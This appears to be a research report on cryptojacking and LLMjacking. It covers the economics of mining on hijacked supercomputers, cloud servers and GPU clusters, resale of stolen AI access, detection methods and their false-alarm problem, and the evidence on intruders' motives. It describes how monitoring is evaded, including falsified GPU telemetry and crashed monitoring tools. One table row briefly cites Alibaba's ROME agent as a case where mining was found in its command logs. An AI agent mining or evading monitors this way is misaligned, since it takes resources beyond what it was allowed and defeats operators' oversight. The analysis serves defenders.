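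MiningBoard's *Monero (XMR) mining*, a page that compares mining hardware and pools, put the network's total at 6.65 billion tries a second in early November. It lists large AMD processors, which draw 280 to 500 watts, as making 46,000 to 92,000 tries a second. A compute node often has two processors. If each makes 60,000 tries a second, the node earns 0.0078 coins a day, or about $3.50.

MiningBoard does not list a rate per core, but server processors of this size typically have 64 to 192 cores, so each core probably makes about 500 to 800 tries a second. At 600 tries per core, a supercomputer with 100,000 cores would make 60 million a second. That is 0.89 percent of the network's total, including the supercomputer's own tries, and would earn 3.9 coins, or $1,725, a day. At 500 to 800 tries per core, it would earn $1,400 to $2,300 a day. About sixty of Bitmain's special-purpose Antminer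 X9s would earn as much as the supercomputer.

The income also depends on the date, because Monero's price and the network's hashrate change. wallstreetONLINE's *Monero Prognose im Juli 2026 nach dem FCMP++-Upgrade* (2026) gives a January high of $798 and a price of about $332 on 8 July. EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026) gives the January peak in hashrate, and Kryptex's *XMR mining pool* gives the hashrate on 25 July. The November row below uses the hashrate from early November.

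| 2026 | Price of a coin | Network, tries per second | Two-processor server, per day | 100,000 cores, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January peaks | $798 | 7.54 billion | $5.49 | $2,720 |
| July | $332 | 4.91 billion | $3.51 | $1,730 |
| 26 November | $446.54 | 6.65 billion | $3.48 | $1,725 |

The price was about a third higher in late November than in July, but the thief's income was the same because the network had also grown by about a third, as it tends to when mining pays better. A price rise can therefore increase a thief's income for only a few weeks.

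Most thieves would earn less than these figures. Mining only at night, for eight hours, would cut income from the supercomputer to under $600 a day. Using 60 percent of the machine, as the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers did, would leave about $1,000. South Africa's Lengau has a little over 32,000 cores, so mining on the whole machine would earn at most about $560 a day, and actually less because its processors date from 2016.

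The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the PoeLLM botnet's earnings. Its 3,400 servers would make about $240 a day in total if each had four cores, or around $2,100 if each were as fast as a good desktop processor. The lower figure is probably closer, because small cloud servers are common among such victims.

Selling 3.9 coins a day should not be difficult. Belov reports that one trading pair on the exchange KuCoin handled about $62.6 million of Monero in 24 hours. But KuCoin announced on 26 November that it would stop trading the coin four days later, which caused the price fall. A rival exchange, MEXC, had stopped on 17 November. Thieves can still use other exchanges or trade directly with buyers, but they have fewer places to turn Monero into dollars than a year ago.

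### What an AI cluster earns, and what it could rent for

GPUs are bad at mining Monero, so a thief on an AI cluster would do better with Pearl, the coin whose mining consists of matrix multiplication. In mid-2026, Kryptex's *NVIDIA DGX B200 GPU* listed revenue of $5,476.85 for a B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. This must be a yearly figure, or about $15 a day, because the electricity cost that Kryptex subtracts matches a full year's use at four cents a kilowatt-hour.

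A thousand B200s would therefore earn $15,000 a day from mining, nearly nine times as much as the supercomputer with 100,000 cores. But MiningBoard put the rental income of a B200 at $143.52 a day in July, so anyone entitled to rent one out would have made more than nine times as much by doing that as by mining.

Pearl's price has since risen from about 44 cents a coin, based on Kryptex's figures, to $1.79 in early November. If a B200 still mined 34 coins a day at that price, it would earn $61 a day, less than half the July rent. It probably mined fewer by then, since the higher price would have attracted more miners.

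The gap is smaller for the older H100. Basu found that an H100 earned slightly more than it cost to rent, but that result depends on a rent of $1.50 an hour. On 31 May the cheapest H100 on the rental marketplace vast.ai cost $1.47 an hour and the median offer was $4.18. A renter who paid the median price would have earned back only 39 cents per dollar. The other rents published that year fall between those two prices. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported a spot price of $2.82 an hour in March, and MiningBoard's daily figure for July works out to $2.12 an hour.

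The income per card from mining Pearl can also fall quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that a rush of new miners halved the top consumer card's estimated revenue to $17.19 a day within weeks of the coin's launch.

A large AI cluster that joined the Pearl network would lower its own earnings per GPU. According to Basu, an H100 makes 500 to 700 trillion tries a second, and the whole network was making 24 billion billion. Ten thousand H100s would add about 6 billion billion and so collect a fifth of all new coins, worth about $326,000 a day at the June price. If their added tries didn't dilute each GPU's share, they would earn about $408,000 a day.

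The thief would then have to sell more than 400,000 coins every day. Tom's Hardware notes that Pearl traded only on minor exchanges and in small volumes, so sales on that scale would probably have pushed the price down. Monero's much larger market would not help a thief with GPUs. It is therefore harder to get the full value of a more valuable stolen cluster by mining a coin.

### What the owner loses

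An owner may lose money on electricity, computing time, cloud bills and clean-up, and these losses differ greatly in size.

Electricity is often the owner's smallest cost. The AMD processors on MiningBoard's list use roughly 6 watts for every thousand tries a second, so the supercomputer in the example would draw about 360 kilowatts for mining. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs $864 a day, half of what the thief earns. Mining adds less than that to the owner's bill, because idle processors also use some power and busy ones would have used it anyway. If the machine would otherwise stand idle, the thief may well gain more than the owner loses.

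Lost computing time matters much more on a busy machine. A supercomputer with 100,000 cores provides 2.4 million core-hours a day. Even at an illustrative price of one cent per core-hour, that time is worth $24,000, or $14 for every dollar the thief earns. The ratios in the insider cases at CSIRO and the NSF-funded centres were similar, between 8 and 19 to one.

Core-hours also don't capture the full value of research time. The loss from a missed conference deadline or a late forecast may far exceed the price of the processors, but taking an hour from a job that could just as well run next week does almost no harm.

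Clean-up costs about the same whether the miner ran for a day or a year. In the case against Roach and Stubbings, the estimated repair cost for one supercomputer was over $300,000, nearly six months of mining income from the machine in the example. A thief caught after a week would have earned about $12,000. The owner would also lose all computing time while the machine was offline, as Bath did for nine days in 2020, whereas a miner usually leaves some capacity for users.

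When Fuentes and colleagues ran a Monero miner on one of their own cloud servers, processor use rose from 13 to 100 percent and the web service on it became very slow or unusable. They consider losing customers worse for a commercial website than the extra running costs.

### Why estimates of cloud losses range from $3.50 to $53

The running costs in that test rose from about $20 to $130 a month. A thief would have earned far less than the extra $110. Earning that much at the November 2026 price would take about 125,000 tries a second, which is more than the two-processor server in the example makes and far more than any machine that normally costs $20 a month to run can make.

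The best-known estimate is that victims lose $53 for every dollar a thief mines. It comes from *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022), a study for the cloud security company Sysdig of TeamTNT, a mining gang that may be only one person. Sysdig's researchers found ten of the gang's Monero wallets, which had received about 40 coins, then worth some $8,100. They also tested the cost of mining on rented Amazon servers and got a median of about $11,000 per coin. At that price, 40 coins would cost roughly the $430,000 that Lang gives as the victims' loss.

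So the $430,000 is what the same mining would have cost at Amazon's prices in an account with no servers already running, not a sum of actual bills. TeamTNT mostly took over servers that were already running, and many cloud customers pay by the hour for a server no matter how heavily it is used. Those victims may have paid nothing extra. Victims whose stolen logins the gang used to start new servers would have paid the full price, and Lang thinks the gang wanted to start new servers where it could.

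Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* notes that the gang may have had other wallets. These would raise both the gain and the estimated loss but hardly change the ratio between them, because Sysdig based its loss estimate on the number of coins. A change in the coin's price or the network's hash rate would change the ratio. The magazine also reports that the campaign used more than 10,000 hijacked machines, so the known wallets received less than a dollar per machine.

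The case of Charles Parks, an American who called himself CP3O, rests on better evidence because it went through a court. From January to August 2021, Parks opened accounts with two large cloud providers under various names and companies, used their computers to mine without breaking in, and did not pay. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*.

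Parks used more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine almost $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero. He earned about $4,000 a day, more than twice the income of the supercomputer in the example. He persuaded the providers to raise his limits and put off their questions about unpaid bills. He falsely told one of them that he was building an online training company that would teach 10,000 students at once. He later boasted in a video that he had spent ten days writing a mining script and then didn't work for the rest of the year.

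He then moved the proceeds through cryptocurrency exchanges, a marketplace for digital collectibles, a payment service and ordinary bank accounts. He spent some of the money on jewellery, first-class hotel rooms and a Mercedes-Benz. The court ordered him to forfeit the car and $500,000.

| Case | Owner's loss | Thief's gain | Loss per dollar gained | What the loss figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
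| TeamTNT | $430,000 | $8,100 | $53 | Estimated cost of the same mining on Amazon's cloud |
| NSF-funded researcher | Over $152,000 | $8,000 to $10,000 | $15 to $19 | Cost of the computing time |
| CSIRO contractor | A$76,668 | A$9,422 | A$8 per A$ | Capacity lost to other users |
| Charles Parks | Over $3.5 million | Nearly $1 million | About $3.50 | Unpaid cloud services |

Parks probably wasted less of the value he stole than TeamTNT did because of what he mined. Ether could still be mined on GPUs in 2021, when cryptocurrency prices were high, and Lang notes that GPU mining would have been more lucrative than mining Monero on ordinary cloud processors. Parks's ratio may also overstate the harm. A cloud provider's price includes its profit, so the $3.5 million was much more than he cost the two companies if the machines would otherwise have been idle, but a fair measure of their loss if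 they were turning other customers away.

### Selling AI access instead

Mining wastes most of the value of stolen computing, so a thief should earn more by selling it to somebody who can use it. The most direct way would be to rent out the hijacked GPUs. There was plenty of demand in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared trying to rent a cluster with trying to buy drugs.

A customer who rents a GPU expects to keep it for days, store data on it and get help when it stops working. A thief may lose the machine at any moment and can't tell the customer why. Mining avoids this problem because it needs no customers. The difficulty of renting out stolen machines may be why the published cases of resale mainly involve access to AI models, which a thief can sell in small pieces.

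That trade is the resale side of LLMjacking. Most companies access a model with an API key, a secret string sent with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. A thief who has the key can set up a server that forwards his own customers' questions to the provider, and the victim gets the bill. If the key stops working, he can switch to another without his customers noticing. He can also forward questions to a victim's own model server if it is open to the internet, in which case the model runs on the victim's GPUs.

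Cohen and Fogel (2026), of the security company Pillar Security, used decoy AI servers to document such a business. They recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026, and traced some of them to an operation they named Bizarre Bazaar. According to Sysdig, automated scans looked for unprotected AI servers, the operators checked what kind of access each one gave, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold the access through Telegram and Discord.

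The marketplace offered access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent below the official price, and took PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. The sellers thus collected 40 to 60 cents for every dollar of AI use that a victim paid for. Victims lost $1.70 to $2.50 for each dollar the sellers gained, so reselling AI access turned stolen computing into money more efficiently than any of the mining cases in the table.

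Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions three recent thefts, which cost one organisation nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation $600,000 in credits and a software architect $25,000. In 2024, Sysdig reported a victim whose bill rose by $30,000 in three hours, and estimated that an attack could cost more than $100,000 a day. Reselling $100,000 of AI use at half price would bring in $50,000, about 29 times what the supercomputer earns from Monero in a day.

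But a thief would need enough customers to use all of that, and none of these reports shows how much of the stolen use anyone resold. Some thieves just want free access for themselves. Resellers also have cheaper sources. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who abuse free trials and promotional offers, or who sell stolen login sessions with software that checks whether they still work. Okta also reports that some providers now detect abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage.

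### Are thieves giving up mining?

Judging by these prices, thieves would generally earn more from AI than from mining, and some are presumably switching, but the choice depends on what they have stolen. Ordinary processors run AI models slowly and there is little demand for stolen time on them, so mining Monero remains their obvious use. A thief who has only an API key can't mine with it. Thieves who mine and thieves who want AI compete for the same machine only when it has GPUs or holds API keys.

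Even then, a thief can both copy keys and mine, as the intruders set out to do in the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft described in August 2026. Copying a key takes seconds and does not slow the miner down. Darktrace noticed mining at the gateway with access to Amazon Bedrock, although the permission to use AI models was probably worth more than a few processors. The intruder may not have noticed the permission, or may have had no way to sell it.

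The 35,000 attack sessions are not good evidence of a move away from mining either. The sessions count attempted attacks, whether or not anything was stolen, and servers that imitate AI services mostly attract people interested in AI services. Many visitors were not looking for computing to resell. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that by the end of January, 60 percent of the attack traffic came from a different group searching for MCP servers, which connect AI models to a company's files and databases.

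Mining has not disappeared. In 2022 Lang called it the most common result of the cloud break-ins that Sysdig saw, and PoeLLM put miners on servers running AI software in 2026. A count of mining and AI resale among the same victims over several years would show whether resale is replacing mining, but nobody seems to have published one. The evidence so far fits a simpler explanation, that thieves have added AI resale to mining as more machines hold something they can resell.

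Pearl could eventually let a thief mine and sell a model's answers with the same GPU calculations, instead of having to choose between the two. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026) sets out the design behind it, in which the multiplications that an AI model needs anyway can also earn coins. Basu estimates that running a real model alongside the mining would lower the hash rate by 10 to 30 percent, a small loss for somebody with paying customers. But the most widely used Pearl miner appears to contain no code for running AI models, so a thief who installed it would only be mining.

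## How do operators detect mining, and why do they miss it?

A running miner uses processors and electricity and exchanges messages with a pool, and operators can measure all three. In publicly documented cases, the first clue was usually simple. CSIRO's staff noticed their systems had slowed down, an NSF-funded centre saw an odd connection to a foreign site, and Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected traffic that looked like mining. Researchers have built detectors to catch less obvious miners. Most did well in tests, but few tests resembled a working cluster.

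### Job records

A scheduler's records show who submitted each job, which nodes ran it and for how long. Many centres also keep totals of the processor time and memory each job used. A mining job typically keeps its processors fully busy for as long as it can, but so do many simulations. Operators therefore have to look for jobs that don't fit their project.

Copos and Peisert (2020) explain in *Catch Me If You Can* why mining is difficult to detect. Job logs usually record only the program's name, which the user chooses and which is often just "a.out", a compiler's default. Totals for a job's resource use are too coarse to tell one program from another, and collecting detailed readings throughout a job slows the machine down.

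An intruder with administrator rights can also start a miner without going through the scheduler. This leaves no job record, but the operator can look for the miner by comparing the job records with the load on each node, since a node without a job should be idle. The comparison doesn't help if the node is running somebody else's job.

The user name in a record can also be misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (2026) describes a gang that gained administrator rights on a victim's Linux servers, then stopped using them because administrator activity tends to set off alerts. Instead, it mined Monero under the identities of several ordinary users, without needing their passwords. Freezing those accounts would have locked out innocent users without removing the intruders.

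### Recognising the program

The contents of a program file are a better clue than its name. A list of the hashes of known miners would catch only exact copies, because even a tiny change to a program gives it a completely different hash. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (Jakobsche and Ciorba, 2024) instead uses fuzzy hashing, which splits a file into pieces, hashes each piece and joins the results, so that similar files get similar hashes. Comparing two fuzzy hashes gives a similarity score from 0 to 100. For example, the function names in two versions of the program OpenMalaria scored 79.

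Jakobsche and Ciorba collected 5,333 program files belonging to 92 scientific applications on the University of Basel's cluster. They trained a classifier, software that learns to sort things into categories, on about half of the files and tested it on the rest. The test included 852 files from 19 applications that the classifier had never seen and was supposed to label "unknown". These files matter most for detecting mining, because mining software would also be unfamiliar to the classifier.

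The classifier labelled 89 percent of the test files correctly. It labelled 75 percent of the unfamiliar files as unknown and mistook the rest for familiar applications. When it labelled a file unknown, it was right 92 percent of the time. These figures imply that it wrongly labelled about 55 of the 1,793 files from familiar applications as unknown, or 3 percent. Its real performance may be slightly better, because one program was in the data under two spellings, "Augustus" and "AUGUSTUS", and the researchers had counted one as familiar and the other as unknown.

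The data contained no miners, only software that the centre had installed rather than programs that users had brought. A miner might be easier to recognise than most unfamiliar programs, since it has little in common with DNA analysis. But the classifier relies mainly on function names, which programmers often remove to save space or to hide how a program works, and it can't handle files without them. It also can't tell Python scripts apart, because they all run through the same program file, the Python interpreter. This is a serious gap on AI clusters, where much of the work runs in Python.

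Scientists also write their own software. Copos and Peisert note that 10 to 50 applications often make up 60 to 80 percent of a centre's workload. The remaining 20 to 40 percent includes a lot of legitimate work that a list of familiar programs would miss.

In *SIREN* (2025), Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues tested fuzzy hashes on LUMI, a working supercomputer in Finland. Twelve volunteers let the researchers record their programs for about 12 weeks. They ran 13,448 jobs, but one person, who used only standard system tools, ran 11,782 of them. Only one of the programs the volunteers had brought themselves had a name and location that gave no hint of what it was. Its fuzzy hashes perfectly matched those of a known climate program.

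The trial showed that the method can identify a program in real jobs, but it barely tested whether the method catches miners, because someone who was mining would not have volunteered. The recording software also misses programs with all their libraries built in and programs inside containers, which are self-contained software packages.

### Processor counters and GPU readings

Operators may still be able to recognise a miner by its behaviour when they can't identify it from its file. Processors have built-in counters for events such as completed instructions and failed attempts to find data in fast memory. A miner does the same kind of calculation for as long as it runs, so the counts settle into a steady pattern.

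In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues point out that reading hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title) hardly slows the machine. The pattern in the counters depends on the coin, because Bitcoin mining mainly loads the processor while Monero mining loads the memory, so they tested their detector on every currency mined by the ten largest pools.

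These counters are much less useful when the miner runs on a GPU, because the main processor then has little to do. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth, 2023) reports that the counters detected mining on ordinary processors with 96 percent accuracy but were not enough to detect GPU miners. Adding GPU readings, such as power and memory use, raised the detection rate for GPU miners to 99.86 percent.

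On the desktop computer studied in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024), miners kept the GPU about 92 percent busy with little variation and filled almost all of its memory, while the load from a game or a 3D design program went up and down. A simple detector based on these differences caught 8 of 10 miner configurations and wrongly flagged 1 of 5 legitimate programs. The two it missed varied their load between 60 and 90 percent. Limiting the load this way reduces a thief's income, as did the 60 percent limit in ShadowRay 2.0.

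A steady, heavy load is a poor sign of mining on an AI cluster, because training a model produces one too. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that separates training from all other work. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, logging nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Only 36 of the runs were mining. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It missed 1.1 percent of the training and mistook 3.06 percent of the other work for training.

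Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was meant to help regulators find hidden AI training, but the operator of a cluster meant only for training could use it to look for other work. It would miss about 3 percent of non-training work and wrongly flag about 1 percent of honest training. The 3 percent figure covers all non-training work, of which mining was a small part. On a cluster that also runs finished models for users, the classifier would flag that work too. Pearl mining may be harder to spot than mining for other coins because it resembles AI work.

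GPU readings are less reliable when users share GPUs. For *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) took GPU readings on a cluster at North Carolina State University. In early runs, other users' jobs made a supposedly idle GPU look 99 percent busy. The researchers solved this by reserving whole GPUs, but a centre short of GPUs can't do that for every user.

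Cloud operators have similar difficulties. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) states that existing detectors for Linux cloud servers often put a heavy load on the machine and do badly against miners that disguise their behaviour.

### When the readings are false

All four of these GPU studies took their readings from Nvidia's own monitoring software, but the SANSAR malware of November 2026 showed that an intruder can falsify those readings. The Hacker News, citing research by Elastic Security Labs, reports that the intruder gained administrator rights and installed an altered copy of the library that monitoring tools use to read the GPUs. The tools then showed the GPUs as 0 percent busy, with made-up temperatures and power levels. Another part of the malware hid selected programs and files.

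A better classifier would not have solved this problem, because it would have received the same false readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if the readings are trustworthy. They propose protecting the readings in hardware and signing them with a key built into the chip, so an intruder can't replace them on the way to the operator.

Tanana hoped that monitoring the GPU through Nvidia's low-level software would defeat some evasion tricks. For example, some miners stop working when a user opens the Windows Task Manager to see what is slowing the computer down. Low-level readings do defeat that trick, but SANSAR's altered library interfered with those readings too.

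Attackers can also stop the monitoring. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that passes GPU readings to a monitoring system. Anyone who could reach the tool over the network could crash it without logging in, and hundreds of GPU servers were exposed. Missing readings are easier to notice than false ones, but this helps only if staff treat them as a possible attack and not as a routine fault.

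### Measuring power from outside

Power meters and network monitors are separate from the compute nodes, so an intruder who controls a node can't simply change their readings. To hide the mining, the intruder would have to break into that equipment too, or make the miner use less power and send less traffic, which would usually reduce the income.

Measurements taken outside a server can also reveal that the readings from its own software are false. Benda and colleagues measured an Nvidia L40S GPU drawing about 45 watts when idle and 349 watts under a full training load. Eight such cards would draw about 360 watts when idle and 2,800 at full load. If the software reported eight idle cards while an outside meter showed them drawing 2,800 watts, the operator would know that one of the two was wrong.

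Copos and Peisert tested whether a power meter can also identify which program is running. They put one sensor on the power supply of a 36-node rack in regular use at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They then ran 12 programs that imitate scientific work, 50 times each, and trained a classifier on how the current rose and fell. At best, 97 percent of its identifications were right and it found 95 percent of the runs it was looking for. Results were modest for some programs when others were running on the same rack. The equipment was realistic, but the test included no mining and nobody trying to hide what they were running.

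Power readings, which the Leibniz centre cited in 2020, are most useful when a machine should be idle. A meter for each server would be more sensitive than one for a whole rack but would cost more.

Operators can also detect mining by measuring the magnetic field around a GPU, which MagTracer does with a $3 sensor, according to Communications of the ACM. A small computer with no network connection analyses the signal and raises the alarm, so a remote intruder cannot reach it. According to Tanana, MagTracer detected more than 98 percent of mining on 14 GPU models, with a false alarm rate below 0.7 percent. Tanana warns that fitting many servers with sensors and connecting them in a separate network would require a significant investment.

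### Watching the network

A miner in a pool registers with the pool's server, which then keeps sending it work. The miner sends back results, often over a connection that stays open for a long time. This produces very little traffic. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded only 65,152 packets in 1,597 minutes of Monero mining, or about 41 a minute.

The simplest defence is to block the addresses of known pools. But pools change their addresses, and intruders can go through relays or run private pools that are on no list, as the gang EGI described in 2020 did. Many pools also encrypt their traffic, which stops tools from searching messages for mining commands. But a classifier can learn to recognise mining traffic from the size and timing of the messages, which encryption doesn't hide.

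In the most realistic test of these methods, *MineShark*, Xi, Fu and colleagues (2025) monitored their campus's internet connection for ten months. Their system found mining connections to 105 pools before the commercial security systems on the same network had blocked them, and 17.6 percent of the connections were encrypted. The system had to analyze traffic in real time, because a terabyte of storage would hold only 13 minutes of it.

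When the classifier flagged a connection, MineShark then checked what else had contacted the suspicious address. In some cases it also contacted the address as a miner would, to see whether the server responded like a mining pool. These checks automatically removed more than 99.3 percent of the false alarms. Nobody knows how much mining MineShark missed, because there was no complete list of the mining on the campus to compare its results with.

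Shi and colleagues used a similar second check in a laboratory. Their classifier scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed mining and false alarms, and they report that the check cut the false alarm rate to below 5 percent, compared with an industry average of about 30 percent. They tested seven currencies. However, about half the traffic they used was mining, while mining is a tiny part of the traffic on a real network. A private pool might also defeat the second check by answering only its own miners.

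Network monitoring can usually trace mining to a machine, but not to a particular job or user. If the miners on many compute nodes send their messages through one relay inside the cluster, a monitor at the edge of the network can trace the mining only to the relay.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if mining is rare. Suppose a large cluster runs 100,000 jobs a day and 10 of them are mining. A detector that catches 95 percent of the mining jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will raise 9 or 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alarm, staff would need 84 hours to check a single day's alarms.

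The share of alarms that are real is

S = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of jobs that are mining, c is the share of mining jobs that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest jobs that it wrongly flags. In a laboratory test where half the jobs are mining, the same detector would be right in 99 percent of its alarms. Overlooking how much this depends on p is called the base-rate fallacy. The table shows how low f has to be on the example cluster.

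| Honest jobs wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% |

Jakobsche and Ciorba's classifier and the one built by Rahman and Tajdari both have error rates that would put them in the top two rows. If a second check removed 99.3 percent of the false alarms, as MineShark's did, the 1,000 false alarms in the example would fall to 7, and more than half of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that an equally good check exists for jobs and that it doesn't dismiss any real miners.

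Operators could also require two signals before flagging a job, such as suspicious GPU readings and contact with an unknown server. If each signal wrongly flagged 1 percent of legitimate jobs and their errors were unrelated, only 0.01 percent of legitimate jobs would trigger both. Requiring both would still catch about 90 percent of the mining. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because an unusual research project may look odd in several ways.

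Staff may have less work than the example suggests, because many jobs can come from one person. In the LUMI trial, one person submitted 88 percent of the jobs, so staff who had cleared that person's program once could have dismissed every later alarm about it. If all ten mining jobs belong to one intruder, staff need to follow up only one true alarm to discover the break-in.

Operators can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more mining. Miners that use little power or resemble the cluster's normal work are the most likely to escape detection, so heavy and careless mining is probably overrepresented among the known cases.

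## Does finding a miner show what the attacker wanted?

A miner on a hijacked machine is good evidence that someone wanted cryptocurrency, but the same person may also have wanted something else. People often conclude from the known cases that most of those who broke into clusters, or misused them from inside, wanted computing time and had little interest in data or model weights. Those cases don't include intruders whom nobody noticed.

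### How good is the evidence in each case?

The table grades the main cases by the best public evidence of motive. "Miner found" means an operator, an official or a security team confirmed the mining. "Press attribution" means news reports gave mining as the purpose without such confirmation. "Disputed" means someone who could examine the evidence rejects or doubts the mining explanation.

| Case | Grade | Basis | Did they take logins or data? |
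|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov engineers, 2017 | Conviction | Court judgments against three employees | None reported |
| CSIRO contractor, 2018 | Conviction | Guilty plea | None reported |
| Charles Parks, 2021 | Conviction | Guilty plea | None reported |
| Roach and Stubbings, 2016–2019 | Charge | Indictment; Roach denies taking part | Logins, according to prosecutors |
| NSF-funded researcher | Miner found | Two centres traced it to his account; he said he was running tests | None reported |
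| Harvard's Odyssey cluster, 2014 | Miner found | The university's email to users | None reported |
| Unnamed academic machines, 2020 | Miner found | EGI's advisory | Unknown |
| First ShadowRay campaign, 2023–2024 | Miner found | Oligo Security's research | Passwords and data |
| ShadowRay 2.0, 2025 | Miner found | The attackers' own scripts | A database login |
| ComfyUI servers, 2026 | Miner found | Files on the attackers' open server | None reported |
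| PoeLLM, 2026 | Miner found | Malware and contact with a mining service | None reported |
| LiteLLM and Kestra servers, 2026 | Miner found | Microsoft's investigation | Keys and passwords, at least from LiteLLM |
| Gateway with access to Amazon Bedrock, 2026 | Miner found | Darktrace's monitoring | None reported |
| Lengau, 2026 | Miner found | A minister's written reply | Unknown |
| ROME, Alibaba's AI agent | Miner found | Logs of the agent's commands | None reported |
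| Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, 2018 | Press attribution | Police confirmed a search but no charges | None reported |
| Hawk, NEMO, Jülich, Taurus and CSCS, 2020 | Press attribution | No operator has confirmed a miner | Logins, at some sites |
| ARCHER, LRZ and Balena, 2020 | Disputed | Denial or doubts from staff | Logins |

The convictions are the best evidence in the table because investigators could question the suspects and search their property or trace their money. However, none of the convictions is for mining itself.

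But all the convicted men were employees except Parks, a customer who did not pay. No outsider in the table has been convicted of breaking in to mine cryptocurrency. The only evidence of intruders' motives is therefore one untested indictment and the miners that people found.

In three of the eight outsider cases where someone found a miner, the intruders also took passwords, keys or data. The intruders in the other five may have done the same, since the published accounts of some cases, such as Lengau and PoeLLM, are incomplete.

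### How Google's figures changed

Eighteen cases are too few to show what intruders usually want. The best-known larger counts come from Threat Horizons, a series of reports on cloud break-ins that Google began in November 2021. The first report covered 50 recently hacked instances, or rented virtual machines, on Google's cloud. Anvilogic's *Google Cloud Threat Horizons* (2021) lists mining as the most common use by a wide margin, at 86 percent. The percentages for all uses add up to 118, so the intruders used some machines for more than one purpose.

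Google reported that mining was the motive for 65 percent of intrusions in the second half of 2023 and nearly 59 percent in the first half of 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024). Google Cloud's *H1 2025 Threat Horizons Report* (2025), which covers the second half of 2024, has no category for mining.

| Period | What Google counted | Mining | Other large categories |
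|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Uses of 50 hacked machines | 86% | Scanning for other targets 10%, attacks on others 8% |
| Second half of 2023 | Goals of intruders | 65% | – |
| First half of 2024 | Goals of intruders | 59% | Attempts to reach other machines, about 24% |
| Second half of 2024 | Actions after getting in | No category | Attempts to reach other machines 62.2%, searches for private keys 13.7%, misuse of access tokens 11.3% |
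| First half of 2025 | Ways of getting in | Not counted | – |
| Second half of 2025 | Goals in cases handled by Mandiant | No category | Data theft 73%, fraud and financial theft 15%, misuse of resources 5% |

A reader who compared only the top and bottom rows would conclude that intruders had switched from mining to data theft. In *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #11 Is Out!*, Chuvakin joked about the missing category: "not sure what happened to cryptomining, I think we fixed it". He had blogged about the series since its second issue, so if he could not tell what had happened to the miners, other readers probably can't either.

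The most likely explanation is that Google changed what it was counting. Trying to reach other machines is a means to a goal, and mining gangs do it too. ShadowRay 2.0 submitted jobs to every node it could find, and each server infected with PoeLLM searched for more. If a gang spread through a company's network and then mined on it, Google could count the attack by its goal, mining, in one edition and by its action, reaching other machines, in the next.

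Google may also have left mining out of its figure for the second half of 2024, when it put attempts to reach other machines at 62.2 percent. The figure of about 24 percent for the first half comes from Enzoic, a company that checks for leaked passwords. If mining made up 59 percent of the first-half total and the categories did not overlap, attempts to reach other machines were 24 of the remaining 41 points, or about 59 percent of what was left. That is close to Google's later figure, so intruders may have behaved much as before. This is only a guess, but it means that the jump from 24 to 62 percent is not good evidence of a change in behaviour.

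Mining certainly continued. The same 2025 report has a chapter on a gang that mined on hijacked cloud accounts, and another on a campaign that put mining malware on badly protected databases.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H2 2025* (2025) gives statistics for the first half of 2025 only on how intruders got in. Its *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) covers intruders' goals again, but uses different data, from cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, had worked on across several cloud providers. The intruders went after data in 73 percent of these cases. In 45 percent, they took data but had not demanded money by the time Mandiant was working on the case, and in 28 percent there were signs of extortion. Google labels 5 percent "resources co-opting", but its examples are phishing pages hosted on a victim's file-sharing service and scam text messages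 sent through a victim's account, not mining.

Mandiant's cases are a poor sample for studying mining. Many took place in online services such as Salesforce and Microsoft 365, where customers have no processors for an intruder to hijack. Companies are also more likely to call in specialists over stolen customer records than over a slow server.

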